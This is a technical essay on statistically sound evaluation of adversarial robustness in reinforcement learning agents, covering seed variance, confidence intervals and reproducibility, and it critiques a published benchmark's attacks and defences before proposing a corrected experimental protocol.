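The experiments cover LunarLander with noise of 0.05, CartPole with noise of 0.2 and a machine maintenance model with noise of 0.5. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary ones, especially at large budgets, even when the bound itself was risk-neutral. On LunarLander, the bounds rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

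The maintenance problem suggests a reason. The best policy there repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy repairs it earlier. This makes a moderately false reading less likely to change the decision, though repairing far too early wastes money. The paper doesn't report how many training runs it used per setting, so the exact value at which the LunarLander bounds start to fall may be partly due to chance.

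The LunarLander budgets run up to 1. If ε and σ are in the same units, $D$ reaches 0.99 at ε = 0.26, and over most of the budget range the ℓ1 bound can be little higher than the lowest possible return. The printed pseudocode is also worth checking before reimplementing the method, because it applies the exponential after every step, whereas the formula applies it once, to the sum of the rewards.

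A certificate and an attack together bracket the true worst case:

$$L(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \min_{\text{all permitted attacks}} J \;\le\; J_{\text{attacked}}(\varepsilon)$$

If the certificate guarantees a score of at least 120 and the strongest attack lowers the score to 170, the worst-case score lies between 120 and 170. A better attack or a tighter proof would narrow this range. Both numbers must refer to the same noisy policy, the same total budget and the same score (the mean or $U_\beta$). One agent is provably more robust than another only if its certificate exceeds the other's score under attack.

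### More episodes of one agent don't test the method

A training seed starts the random number generators for a whole training run, so each one produces a different agent. An evaluation seed only determines the test episodes for a trained agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to a single animal. Testing one agent over many episodes is like running one rat through a maze a thousand times, which gives a precise picture of only that rat.

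Suppose average returns vary between trained agents with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and the returns of one agent vary between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. The variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar J) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

More episodes shrink only the last term. Take $\sigma_T = 40$ and $\sigma_E = 100$ as invented values for a defended lander:

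| Design | True standard error | Standard error calculated from episodes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 120 episodes | 41 | 9 |
| 1 agent, 10,000 episodes | 40 | 1 |
| 10 agents, 12 episodes each | 16 | Not needed |

With one agent, the error bar shrinks from 9 to 1 while the real uncertainty about the training method stays at about 40. The evaluator can't detect this, because a single agent provides no estimate of $\sigma_T$. Spreading the same 120 episodes over ten agents cuts the true error by more than half. A learned adversary adds more variation, since its training also depends on a seed.

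Returns across training runs often don't follow a bell curve, so small samples can be misleading. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN agents performed very badly on the PuddleWorld task. A sample of ten training runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of these agents, which leads to overestimating the average return and underestimating the spread. About 20 runs were enough to reveal the variation.

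*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 training seeds on eight tasks to measure how the number of seeds affects uncertainty. The half-width of the 95 per cent interval was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30 per cent with all 20 seeds. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few agents happened to score similarly.

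To plan the number of agents, an evaluator can start from the smallest difference Δ that would matter. For a 95 per cent confidence level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma_T^2}{\Delta^2}$$

agents, if the variation between episodes is small. With $\sigma_T = 40$, detecting a 40-point difference takes 16 agents per defence and a 20-point difference takes 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same calculation for reinforcement learning of language models. At a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, a gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per method and a gain of 2 points needs 99.

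### Intervals from a handful of runs

The standard 95 per cent interval for a mean is $\bar x \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ agents' scores. The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three agents, 2.26 for ten and close to 1.96 for large samples. If three agents score 180, 200 and 220, the interval is 200 ± 50. Error bars of one standard error would be ± 12. With three agents and normally distributed scores, such bars contain the true mean only about 58 per cent of the time.

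The bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval without assuming a normal distribution. It draws $n$ scores with replacement from the $n$ observed ones, calculates their mean, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those means. Each score has to summarise a whole training run, because drawing single episodes would repeat the mistake in the table above.

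Three runs are too few for a percentile bootstrap interval. A resample consists of three copies of the lowest score with probability 1/27, or 3.7 per cent, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest score. The 97.5th percentile is likewise the highest, and the "95 per cent interval" for the three landers is their full range, 180 to 220. If the true distribution is symmetric, the range of three values contains its mean only 75 per cent of the time.

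In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran 100 training runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from them. They found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and accurate from about ten. They recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task, so every resample keeps the same mix of tasks.

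They also recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. For $n$ sorted scores and $k = \lfloor n/4 \rfloor$, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives it as

$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}$$

In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the interquartile mean (IQM) over all games and runs had much narrower confidence intervals than the median over games, which needed 50 to 100 runs for a reliable comparison. Their open-source library, *rliable*, calculates the IQM and stratified bootstrap confidence intervals.

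The IQM suits a set of tasks where a few very easy or impossible ones would dominate the mean. On a single task, it can discard the failures that a robustness benchmark is meant to find. If nine defended landers score −300, 180, 200, 210, 215, 220, 230, 240 and 250 under attack, the mean is 161, but the IQM, which leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, is 215. Patterson and colleagues saw similar failures in some DQN landers, which flew off into the distance and collected huge penalties until the time limit. An evaluator who reports an IQM should also report the share of agents above a few fixed returns, such as 0, 100 and 200.

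A confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average score and shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains the scores of, say, 90 per cent of the agents a method produces, and with more runs its width approaches the width of that range. A researcher comparing two methods needs the confidence interval, while a company that will train and install one agent learns more from the tolerance interval.

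The confidence intervals for two defences may overlap even when the defences clearly differ, so the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference itself. These intervals should be wider when there are many comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good defences, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one 95 per cent interval wrongly excludes zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, this raises the confidence level of each interval from 95 to 99.75 per cent.

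### When pairing seeds helps

Two methods can share their seeds, so that run 7 of each starts from the same random numbers. The evaluator subtracts one score from the other within each pair and calculates an interval for the mean difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variances for two methods with scores $Y_1$ and $Y_0$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}} - \frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)$$

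If two methods' scores have the same spread and correlation ρ across seeds, running both methods on the same seeds multiplies the variance of their estimated difference by $1-\rho$, compared with using independent seeds. In Sharma's simulated economy, with 22 shared seeds, correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The estimated effect of a basic income on an index of wealth inequality was −0.039. Paired seeds gave an interval from −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero, while independent seeds gave one from −0.097 to 0.018.

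Deep reinforcement learning may have much lower correlations. Agarwal and colleagues ran one algorithm 100 times on Atari games, then repeated the runs with the same seeds on graphics processors (GPUs). The correlation between the two sets of scores was small. If scores from the same algorithm barely correlate when the seeds are reused, scores from two different training-time defences probably won't correlate either.

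At zero correlation, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but reduces precision in small samples, because three pairs require a t multiplier of 4.30, whereas two independent groups of three require 2.78. A negative correlation makes pairing less precise than using independent seeds. Evaluators should therefore publish the correlation with the paired result.

Pairing is much more reliable for inference-time defences because the same policy runs with and without the filter. Sharing evaluation seeds gives both versions the same starting positions. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends seeding each source of randomness separately and reusing the seeds for every method. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* did this with 50 training seeds and calculated its intervals from 50,000 resamples.

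Papers that combine pairing with the interquartile mean (IQM) should state whether they report the IQM of the paired differences or the difference between the two IQMs. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) points out that these can differ.

### The best agent and the median agent

The best agent's score tends to rise with the number of agents trained. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 points, the best of five agents is on average 47 points above the method's mean, and the best of 20 is 75 points above it. Someone who trains 20 agents with a new defence and five with an old one, then compares the best of each, would on average report a 28-point advantage for the new defence even if the two were equally effective.

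Reporting the highest score reached at any time during training introduces the same bias. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results of DER, an algorithm for Atari games, with the maximum-based procedure used to evaluate CURL, a competing algorithm. DER then scored far above CURL's published result, although CURL had appeared to be the better algorithm.

Reporting the median agent avoids this upward bias and describes a fairly typical result. However, two defences can have the same median even if 40 per cent of one defence's agents collapse under attack and none of the other's do. The standard deviation printed beside a median agent usually comes from that agent's test episodes, so it does not measure variation between agents.

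An evaluator who trains 17 agents and sorts them by score can use the fifth and thirteenth scores as a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true median. The evaluator should choose the median agent on one set of episodes, report its return on another set, and publish the scores of the other 16 agents.

A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative of its training run. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the return of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points across its last 20 checkpoints, depending on the variant and task. The paper therefore averages over the last checkpoints. This averaging works for clean returns, but doing the same for attacked returns would require attacking every checkpoint, so a benchmark may have to use the final checkpoint and accept the noise.

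### What a run has to record

A reader should be able to repeat the evaluation exactly and the training approximately. The following records make this possible:

| Record | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Environment, libraries, code revision, GPU model and driver | A new version of the task changes the clean return |
| Episode rules | Time limit, rewards, definition of a violation | A short limit cuts off the penalties of a stuck agent |
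| Checkpoints | Every victim and learned adversary, frozen observation scales, memory settings of filters | Nobody can run a new attack on the same agents |
| Attack settings | ε with norm and units, steps, step size, restarts, loss, tuning trials | A default value silently replaces the one in the paper |
| Seeds | Separate seeds for training, episodes, attack and defence | Two components draw the same random numbers |
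| Logs | Return, length and violations for every episode, and failed runs | Readers can't calculate other scores or intervals |
| Samples of episodes | True and altered observations, actions and rewards at each step | A mismatch in the returns is hard to trace |

The episode limit affects results more than it may appear to. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on the Mountain Car task with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shortest limit cut off the worst episodes, which made the average look better and the runs look more alike.

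Mohan and colleagues' library shows a simple way to generate episode seeds. For experiment seed $s$ and episode number ℓ, it uses

$$s_{\text{ep}} = (10007\,s + \ell) \bmod 2^{31}$$

Episodes 0 to 39 have seeds 0 to 39 for $s = 0$ and 10,007 to 10,046 for $s = 1$. The formula doesn't depend on the attack, the defence or ε, so every combination uses the same episode seeds, which allows paired comparisons. The seeds overlap if an experiment has more than 10,007 episodes, because episode 10,007 of $s = 0$ has the same seed as episode 0 of $s = 1$. These seeds cover only the evaluation, so the training seeds need a separate record.

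A digest, a short code calculated from a file, lets anyone check whether a repeated run matches to the last digit. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded SHA-1 digests of its trajectories. A digest changes completely if a single number differs, so it can detect a mismatch but can't show how large it is. Measuring that requires the saved samples of episodes.

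Seeds can't make every calculation on a GPU repeatable. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that may change between runs, and rounding after each addition can make the result depend on that order. In single precision, for example, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ is 1, but $10^8 + (-10^8 + 1)$ is 0. During training, a tiny rounding difference can change one action and, as a result, all the data the agent collects afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues add that a seed in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, guarantees the same result only on the same hardware.

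Attacked episodes are harder to reproduce than clean ones. In FGSM, a rounding error in a gradient close to zero can turn a perturbation of +ε into −ε. Saving the altered observations lets others replay the original episode even if their GPU would compute a different attack. Training usually can't be replayed this way, and even if it could, repeating the same seeds would only reproduce the same agents. A better test is to train new agents and check whether the difference between the defences falls within the published interval.

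## A published benchmark examined: RoAd-RL's 192 configurations

In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues published RoAd-RL with a benchmark of six agents. DQN, PPO and SAC were each used to train one agent on LunarLander and one on Highway, in which a car has to drive fast through traffic without colliding. All six were trained with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3.

The evaluation tested each agent under four attack conditions (no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA) and eight defence conditions, including no defence, for a total of 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each configuration ran at five values of ε (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05), with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 in all.

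The score is the AUC-ε divided by the same agent's area without an attack or a defence. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score normally means a negative average return. With these budgets, 65 per cent of the weight falls on ε = 0.025 and 0.05. Each table cell gives an agent's scores under FGSM, PGD and JSMA, in that order.

| Defence | LunarLander, DQN | LunarLander, PPO | LunarLander, SAC | Highway, SAC |
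|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 / 0.848 / 0.920 | 1.282 / 1.428 / 1.471 | 0.967 / 0.590 / 0.802 | 1.002 / 1.004 / 1.003 |
| Moving average | 0.805 / 0.871 / 0.885 | 0.825 / 1.316 / 1.299 | 0.970 / 0.752 / 0.837 | 0.541 / 0.530 / 0.547 |
| Median | 0.794 / 0.847 / 0.886 | 1.468 / 1.426 / 1.474 | 0.968 / 0.656 / 0.819 | 0.530 / 0.546 / 0.549 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.728 / 0.804 / 0.813 | 1.293 / 1.884 / 1.651 | 0.827 / 0.556 / 0.663 | 1.001 / 1.003 / 1.002 |
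| Feature squeezing | 0.547 / 0.429 / 0.431 | 1.510 / 1.675 / 1.762 | 0.387 / 0.346 / 0.285 | 0.987 / 0.979 / 0.982 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.453 / −0.467 / −0.499 | −16.6 / −16.4 / −16.7 | −0.862 / −0.846 / −0.851 | 0.318 / 0.302 / 0.314 |
| Detector | −2.018 / −2.019 / −2.027 | −11.7 / −11.7 / −11.7 | −0.633 / −0.634 / −0.737 | 0.153 / 0.170 / 0.166 |

Across the same 21 combinations of attack and defence, the Highway DQN agent scored between 0.911 and 1.001, and the Highway PPO agent scored 1.000 every time. Mohan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends heavily on the task and the algorithm, that temporal smoothing performs consistently well, and that some defences do more harm than the attacks.

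### Smoothing against an attacker who ignores it

The best evidence for smoothing is the SAC lander under PGD, where the moving average raised the score from 0.590 to 0.752. The gain is about 46 points if the lander's clean return was near 286, its best average over 200 training episodes. Mohan and colleagues report a recovery of about 27 per cent, which is the gain relative to the attacked score. As a share of the score lost to the attack, the recovery is 40 per cent.

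The other results are much less favourable, so "consistently" is too strong a word. Across the 18 combinations of agent and attack, the moving average raised the score in six, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in three. Five of the six gains are below 0.04. The DQN lander's gain under FGSM, for example, is 0.012. The standard error of such a difference is about 0.025 if episode returns have a standard deviation of 100 points, or somewhat less if both runs share their episode seeds. On Highway, the moving average roughly halved the SAC agent's score, although the attacks had not harmed that agent.

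Even the SAC lander's gain holds only against an attack that doesn't account for the defence, and the filter would not reduce a constant error. Mohan and colleagues' package page shows the attack and defence in the same order as the paper, so users who follow the examples run the same weak test.

Mohan and colleagues suggest that averaging worked because it suppresses perturbations that are correlated over time. But the filter's variance formula implies that averaging removes less as the correlation gets stronger. If the filter did reduce the perturbations on the SAC lander, they probably changed a lot from step to step. A log of the perturbations would be enough to check this, without running any new episodes.

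### Why one gradient step beat ten

FGSM reduced the DQN lander's score to 0.793, while PGD, which is usually the stronger attack, reduced it only to 0.848. According to Mohan and colleagues, a single gradient step is enough to move the observation across a sensitive decision boundary. This would explain why FGSM works, but not why PGD's ten steps did less damage than one.

The step size offers a better explanation. PGD took $K = 10$ steps of size ε/10. Suppose it starts at the true observation and the gradient of one feature has the opposite sign in $m$ of the ten steps. The feature then moves by

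$$|\delta_i| = \varepsilon\,\frac{|K - 2m|}{K}$$

If three of the ten steps reverse direction, the feature ends 0.4ε from its true value, and if five do, it ends where it began. It moves the full ε only if the gradient's sign never changes, whereas FGSM moves every feature with a non-zero gradient by ε in one step. PGD with these settings may therefore have used less than half of its budget.

The library also offers a random starting point, but this doesn't solve the problem. A feature that starts at −0.6ε and moves up in all ten steps ends at only 0.4ε. If the starting points are uniformly distributed and the sign never changes, the average final displacement is 0.75ε.

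Other results fit this explanation. FGSM also did more damage than PGD to the LunarLander PPO agent (1.282 against 1.428) and the Highway DQN agent (0.969 against 0.989), and all three agents have discrete actions and ℓ∞ budgets. But PGD may instead have reached a higher loss while harming the return less, or the earlier gap of 0.055 may be partly chance, since it is only about two standard errors under the assumption above.

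The deciding run repeats PGD on the same DQN lander and episode seeds, using steps of ε/4 and returning the highest-loss point it finds. Ten steps of this size can cross the whole permitted range. Running 120 episodes at each of four non-zero budgets takes 480 episodes. The evaluator should also record the loss each attack reaches on a fixed set of observations.

| Result of the run | Most likely explanation |
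|---|---|
| The new PGD reaches a higher loss than the old one and does more damage than FGSM | The old steps were too small |
| The new PGD reaches a higher loss than FGSM but still does less damage | The loss is a poor guide to the return |
| The gap between FGSM and the old PGD disappears on fresh episodes | Chance |

The SAC lander shows the reverse pattern, scoring 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD. JSMA reduced the same agent's score to 0.802, a larger drop than under FGSM, which also contradicts the statement that JSMA is the weakest attack on LunarLander. FGSM's weakness here may come from the loss function. If the loss measures how far the action moves from the one chosen at the true observation, its gradient at that observation is zero, as in the MAD attack. FGSM would then do nothing or, if rounding errors leave a tiny gradient, take a full step in a meaningless direction. PGD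 avoids this problem if it starts from a random perturbation, and JSMA avoids it by using the gradient of the policy's output instead of the loss.

The published material doesn't define the SAC loss, so this is a guess. Printing the size of the gradient at a few true observations would test it. A random-noise attack would also have helped, because FGSM would do about as much damage as noise if the guess is right, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

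### Agents that can't show whether a defence works

The LunarLander PPO agent's scores range from −16.7 to 1.884. Mohan and colleagues warn against interpreting its values above 1 as robustness and describe the agent as near a random baseline. Yet its best training average was 122.5, whereas a lander that acts at random usually crashes and scores well below zero. PPO can also do much better on this task. *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, by the Hugging Face user araffin, lists a mean of 233.6 for an agent trained with the same library, and SLM Lab's *Discrete Benchmark* lists an average of 214 over four training sessions.

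If the best training averages of the DQN and SAC landers approximate their clean returns, outlier clipping gave them average returns of roughly −124 to −247. If it left the PPO lander with a similar return, that lander's ratio of about −16.6 implies a clean return of 7 to 15. The same calculation with the detector gives 15 to 47. The evaluated PPO agent was therefore probably much worse than its best training average, with a clean return close to zero rather than close to a random policy's.

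If the denominator is 15, the score of 1.884 is an improvement of 13 points, which is tiny on this task. If it is 122.5, the improvement is 108 points, and the score of −16.7 would mean an average return below −2,000. Publishing the returns in points would have avoided this ambiguity.

The Highway PPO agent's perfect scores have a simpler explanation: it may ignore its observations. Its scores stayed at 1.000 even with outlier clipping and the detector, which badly disrupted the SAC agent on the same road. The reward supports this reading. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* documentation gives a default episode of 40 seconds with one decision per second. In the source code from the Farama Foundation, the reward for a step on the road is

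$$r = \frac{0.4\,v + 0.1\,\ell - c + 1}{1.5}$$

where $v$ rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, $\ell$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and $c$ is 1 after a collision. A car that slows to 20 m/s, stays in its lane and never crashes earns between 0.667 and 0.733 per step, or 26.7 to 29.3 per episode. The average over the four lanes is 28.0, plus a little because the car starts at 25 m/s. The PPO agent's best training average was 28.1.

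An agent that had learned only to slow down would get this return at any ε and with any filter. Sending the agent one fixed observation for the whole episode would test for this and takes little compute. If the return doesn't change, the score of 1.000 contains no information about attacks or defences.

The Highway DQN agent looks doubtful for a different reason. Its best training average was 19.1, but even the slowest crash-free episode earns 26.7 under the default settings, so at least 28 per cent of its episodes in that period must have ended in a crash. Some of those crashes may have been caused by the random actions that DQN takes to explore. When an agent already crashes this often, an attack has less performance to reduce, so scores near 1 are weak evidence that the agent is robust.

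The SAC agent's best average on Highway was 163.5, but the default task has a maximum total reward of 40. EnvPool, a library with its own version of the task, also limits episodes to 40 decisions by default. The SAC agent must have had longer episodes, a different reward or both, and Mohan and colleagues don't report which. The three algorithms may therefore have been compared on different Highway tasks. The package's repository lists a separate training script for each of the three agents, and those scripts are the first place to look for the settings.

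### One agent per algorithm, and different attackers

The benchmark's three seeds appear to be evaluation seeds. Mohan and colleagues list one training result per algorithm and task, and their package's sweep function takes a single trained policy and a list of seeds for the test episodes. A result such as SAC's weakness under PGD therefore comes from one SAC agent, and another training run might produce a more robust one.

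The comparison of SAC with DQN is also uneven, because SAC faced ℓ2 budgets and DQN faced ℓ∞ budgets, which allow larger perturbations. The Highway SAC agent's scores of about 1.00 without a defence therefore come from a rather weak test. The SAC lander's loss under PGD is more informative, because it exceeded the DQN lander's loss even though the attack on SAC was more tightly limited.

The released package offers both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for FGSM and PGD, so an evaluator could use ℓ∞ for every agent. It lists only ℓ∞ for JSMA. If the benchmark used that version, the SAC agents faced FGSM and PGD under ℓ2 but JSMA under ℓ∞. Changing two features by ε each gives an ℓ2 length of 1.41ε, which exceeds the budget of the other two attacks.

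The published scores also cover fewer than 192 configurations. The paper's table has seven defence conditions (six defences and no defence), but a total of 192 requires eight. The missing one is probably NormalizeClip, a filter that projects observations to the range from −1 to 1 and appears in both the paper's list of defences and the package. Its results would be useful because a policy trained on unscaled observations may fail when a filter changes their scale.

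The table also omits the runs without an attack. In total, 126 of the 192 configurations have a published score. Another six are the clean baselines, whose score is 1 by definition, and the other 60 are missing. Of those 60, 42 would have shown directly how much each defence reduces performance when there is no attack.

### The harm that some defences do

The finding that some defences do more harm than the attacks holds despite these objections, even without the missing clean runs. With the detector, the DQN lander scored −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under three quite different attacks, while the undefended agent never scored below 0.793. Since the score hardly depends on the attack, the damage must come almost entirely from the detector. On Highway, the attacks didn't hurt the SAC agent, but outlier clipping reduced its score to about 0.31 and the detector reduced it to about 0.16.

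These differences are far too large to be chance variation between episodes, and outlier clipping and the detector harmed four of the six agents. The oblivious attacks don't weaken the finding, because a well-designed adaptive attack would make the defended agents perform even worse.

Feature squeezing also hurt performance on LunarLander, reducing the SAC agent's score under FGSM from 0.967 to 0.387. With 16 levels between −1 and 1, rounding alone can change a reading by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack budget of 0.05. If the observations have a wider range, the rounding is coarser.

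Mohan and colleagues attribute the failures of outlier clipping and the detector to the memory these defences keep. This explanation is too broad, since the moving average also keeps a memory and did little harm to the DQN and SAC landers. More specific faults are plausible. Both leg flags are 0 for most of a flight, so their median absolute deviation is 0. When a leg touches the ground and its flag changes to 1, a filter that applies the clipping rule literally treats the 1 as an outlier and resets the flag to 0, so the agent would keep flying the craft after it has landed.

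The detector may get stuck in a similar way. It replaces a suspicious reading with the last accepted one, but the real craft keeps moving, so the next reading is even further from the stored values. The detector could go on rejecting every reading until the lander crashes. Another possible cause is that the detector's memory isn't cleared between episodes. Researchers could tell these faults apart using logs of the filtered observations.

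The result is therefore a good reason to test every defence without an attacker, but it doesn't show that outlier clipping or detection can't work. Version 0.0.2 of the package isn't enough to investigate the result, because it lacks the detector and clips outliers by a different rule. The package page doesn't link to any trained agents, and the 61 kB source archive is too small to contain the six networks.

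### The corrected experiment

Testing the same claims properly requires more agents, a stronger attacker and returns reported in points. The protocol below keeps the paper's two tasks, three algorithms and all seven listed defences.

1. **Train ten agents for each algorithm and task.** Use tuned settings and give the three Highway algorithms the same episode length and reward. Record the environment version: RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training settings for the library, switched its LunarLander settings from version 2 to version 3 in the release that added support for Gymnasium 1.0. Before testing any defence, retune an algorithm if its median LunarLander agent scores below 200, or if its median Highway agent does no better than a car that always slows down.
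2. **Run every agent without an attack,** once with no defence and once with each of the seven. Also run each undefended agent on one fixed observation per episode. If this barely changes the return, exclude the agent from the comparison of defences.
3. **Attack the undefended agents** with random noise, FGSM and PGD at the four non-zero budgets. Use ℓ∞ and the same frozen scales for every agent on a task. PGD takes 50 steps from each of 5 random starts and keeps the point with the highest loss. For the DQN landers, add the original ten steps of ε/10.
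4. **Attack the defended agents** with random noise, oblivious PGD and adaptive PGD. The adaptive version holds its perturbation for several steps against the moving average and the median, uses a smooth substitute for rounding, and averages its gradients over the Gaussian noise. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* is a tutorial on such averaging with PGD. Against the detector, the attack tries both staying hidden and triggering an alarm.
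5. **Train adversaries against the SAC landers** at ε = 0.025, with and without the moving average. Try three settings per case, choose the most damaging adversary on 20 episodes, and report its result on 20 others.
6. **Compare returns in points.** For each agent, subtract its lowest attacked return without the defence from its lowest attacked return with it, then calculate an interval over the ten differences.

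The original six agents trained for 19,005 episodes in total, which gives a rough estimate of how much training is needed. The table is based on assumed values of 20 test episodes per agent in each case and 3,000 training episodes per adversary.

| Part | Calculation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training the agents | 10 × 19,005 | 190,050 |
| Clean runs | 60 agents × 8 conditions × 20 | 9,600 |
| Fixed observation | 60 × 20 | 1,200 |
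| Attacks without a defence | 60 × 3 attacks × 4 budgets × 20 | 14,400 |
| Original PGD on the DQN landers | 10 × 4 × 20 | 800 |
| Attacks with a defence | 60 × 7 defences × 3 attacks × 4 budgets × 20 | 100,800 |
| Training the adversaries | 10 agents × 2 conditions × 3 settings × 3,000 | 180,000 |
| Choosing and testing the adversaries | 60 × 20 + 20 × 20 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 498,450 |

This design has ten times as many agents as the published benchmark but uses 128,400 test episodes, only 11 per cent more than the benchmark's 115,200. The increase is small partly because the design leaves out repeated episodes. A clean run doesn't depend on ε, and at ε = 0 every attack leaves the observation unchanged. Since the published benchmark reused its episode seeds, up to 40,320 of its episodes may have been exact copies of others.

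PGD with these settings needs 250 gradients for every decision, or 100,000 for a flight of 400 steps, so episode counts understate the computation required for the stronger attacks. Running the clean tests first can reduce it. If outlier clipping, the detector and feature squeezing again ruin the clean return, dropping them removes 43,200 attacked episodes. An evaluator who can run only part of the protocol should start with the ten SAC landers, with and without the moving average, under adaptive PGD, because this tests the benchmark's most promising result for a defence. It takes 1,600 test episodes once the agents are trained.
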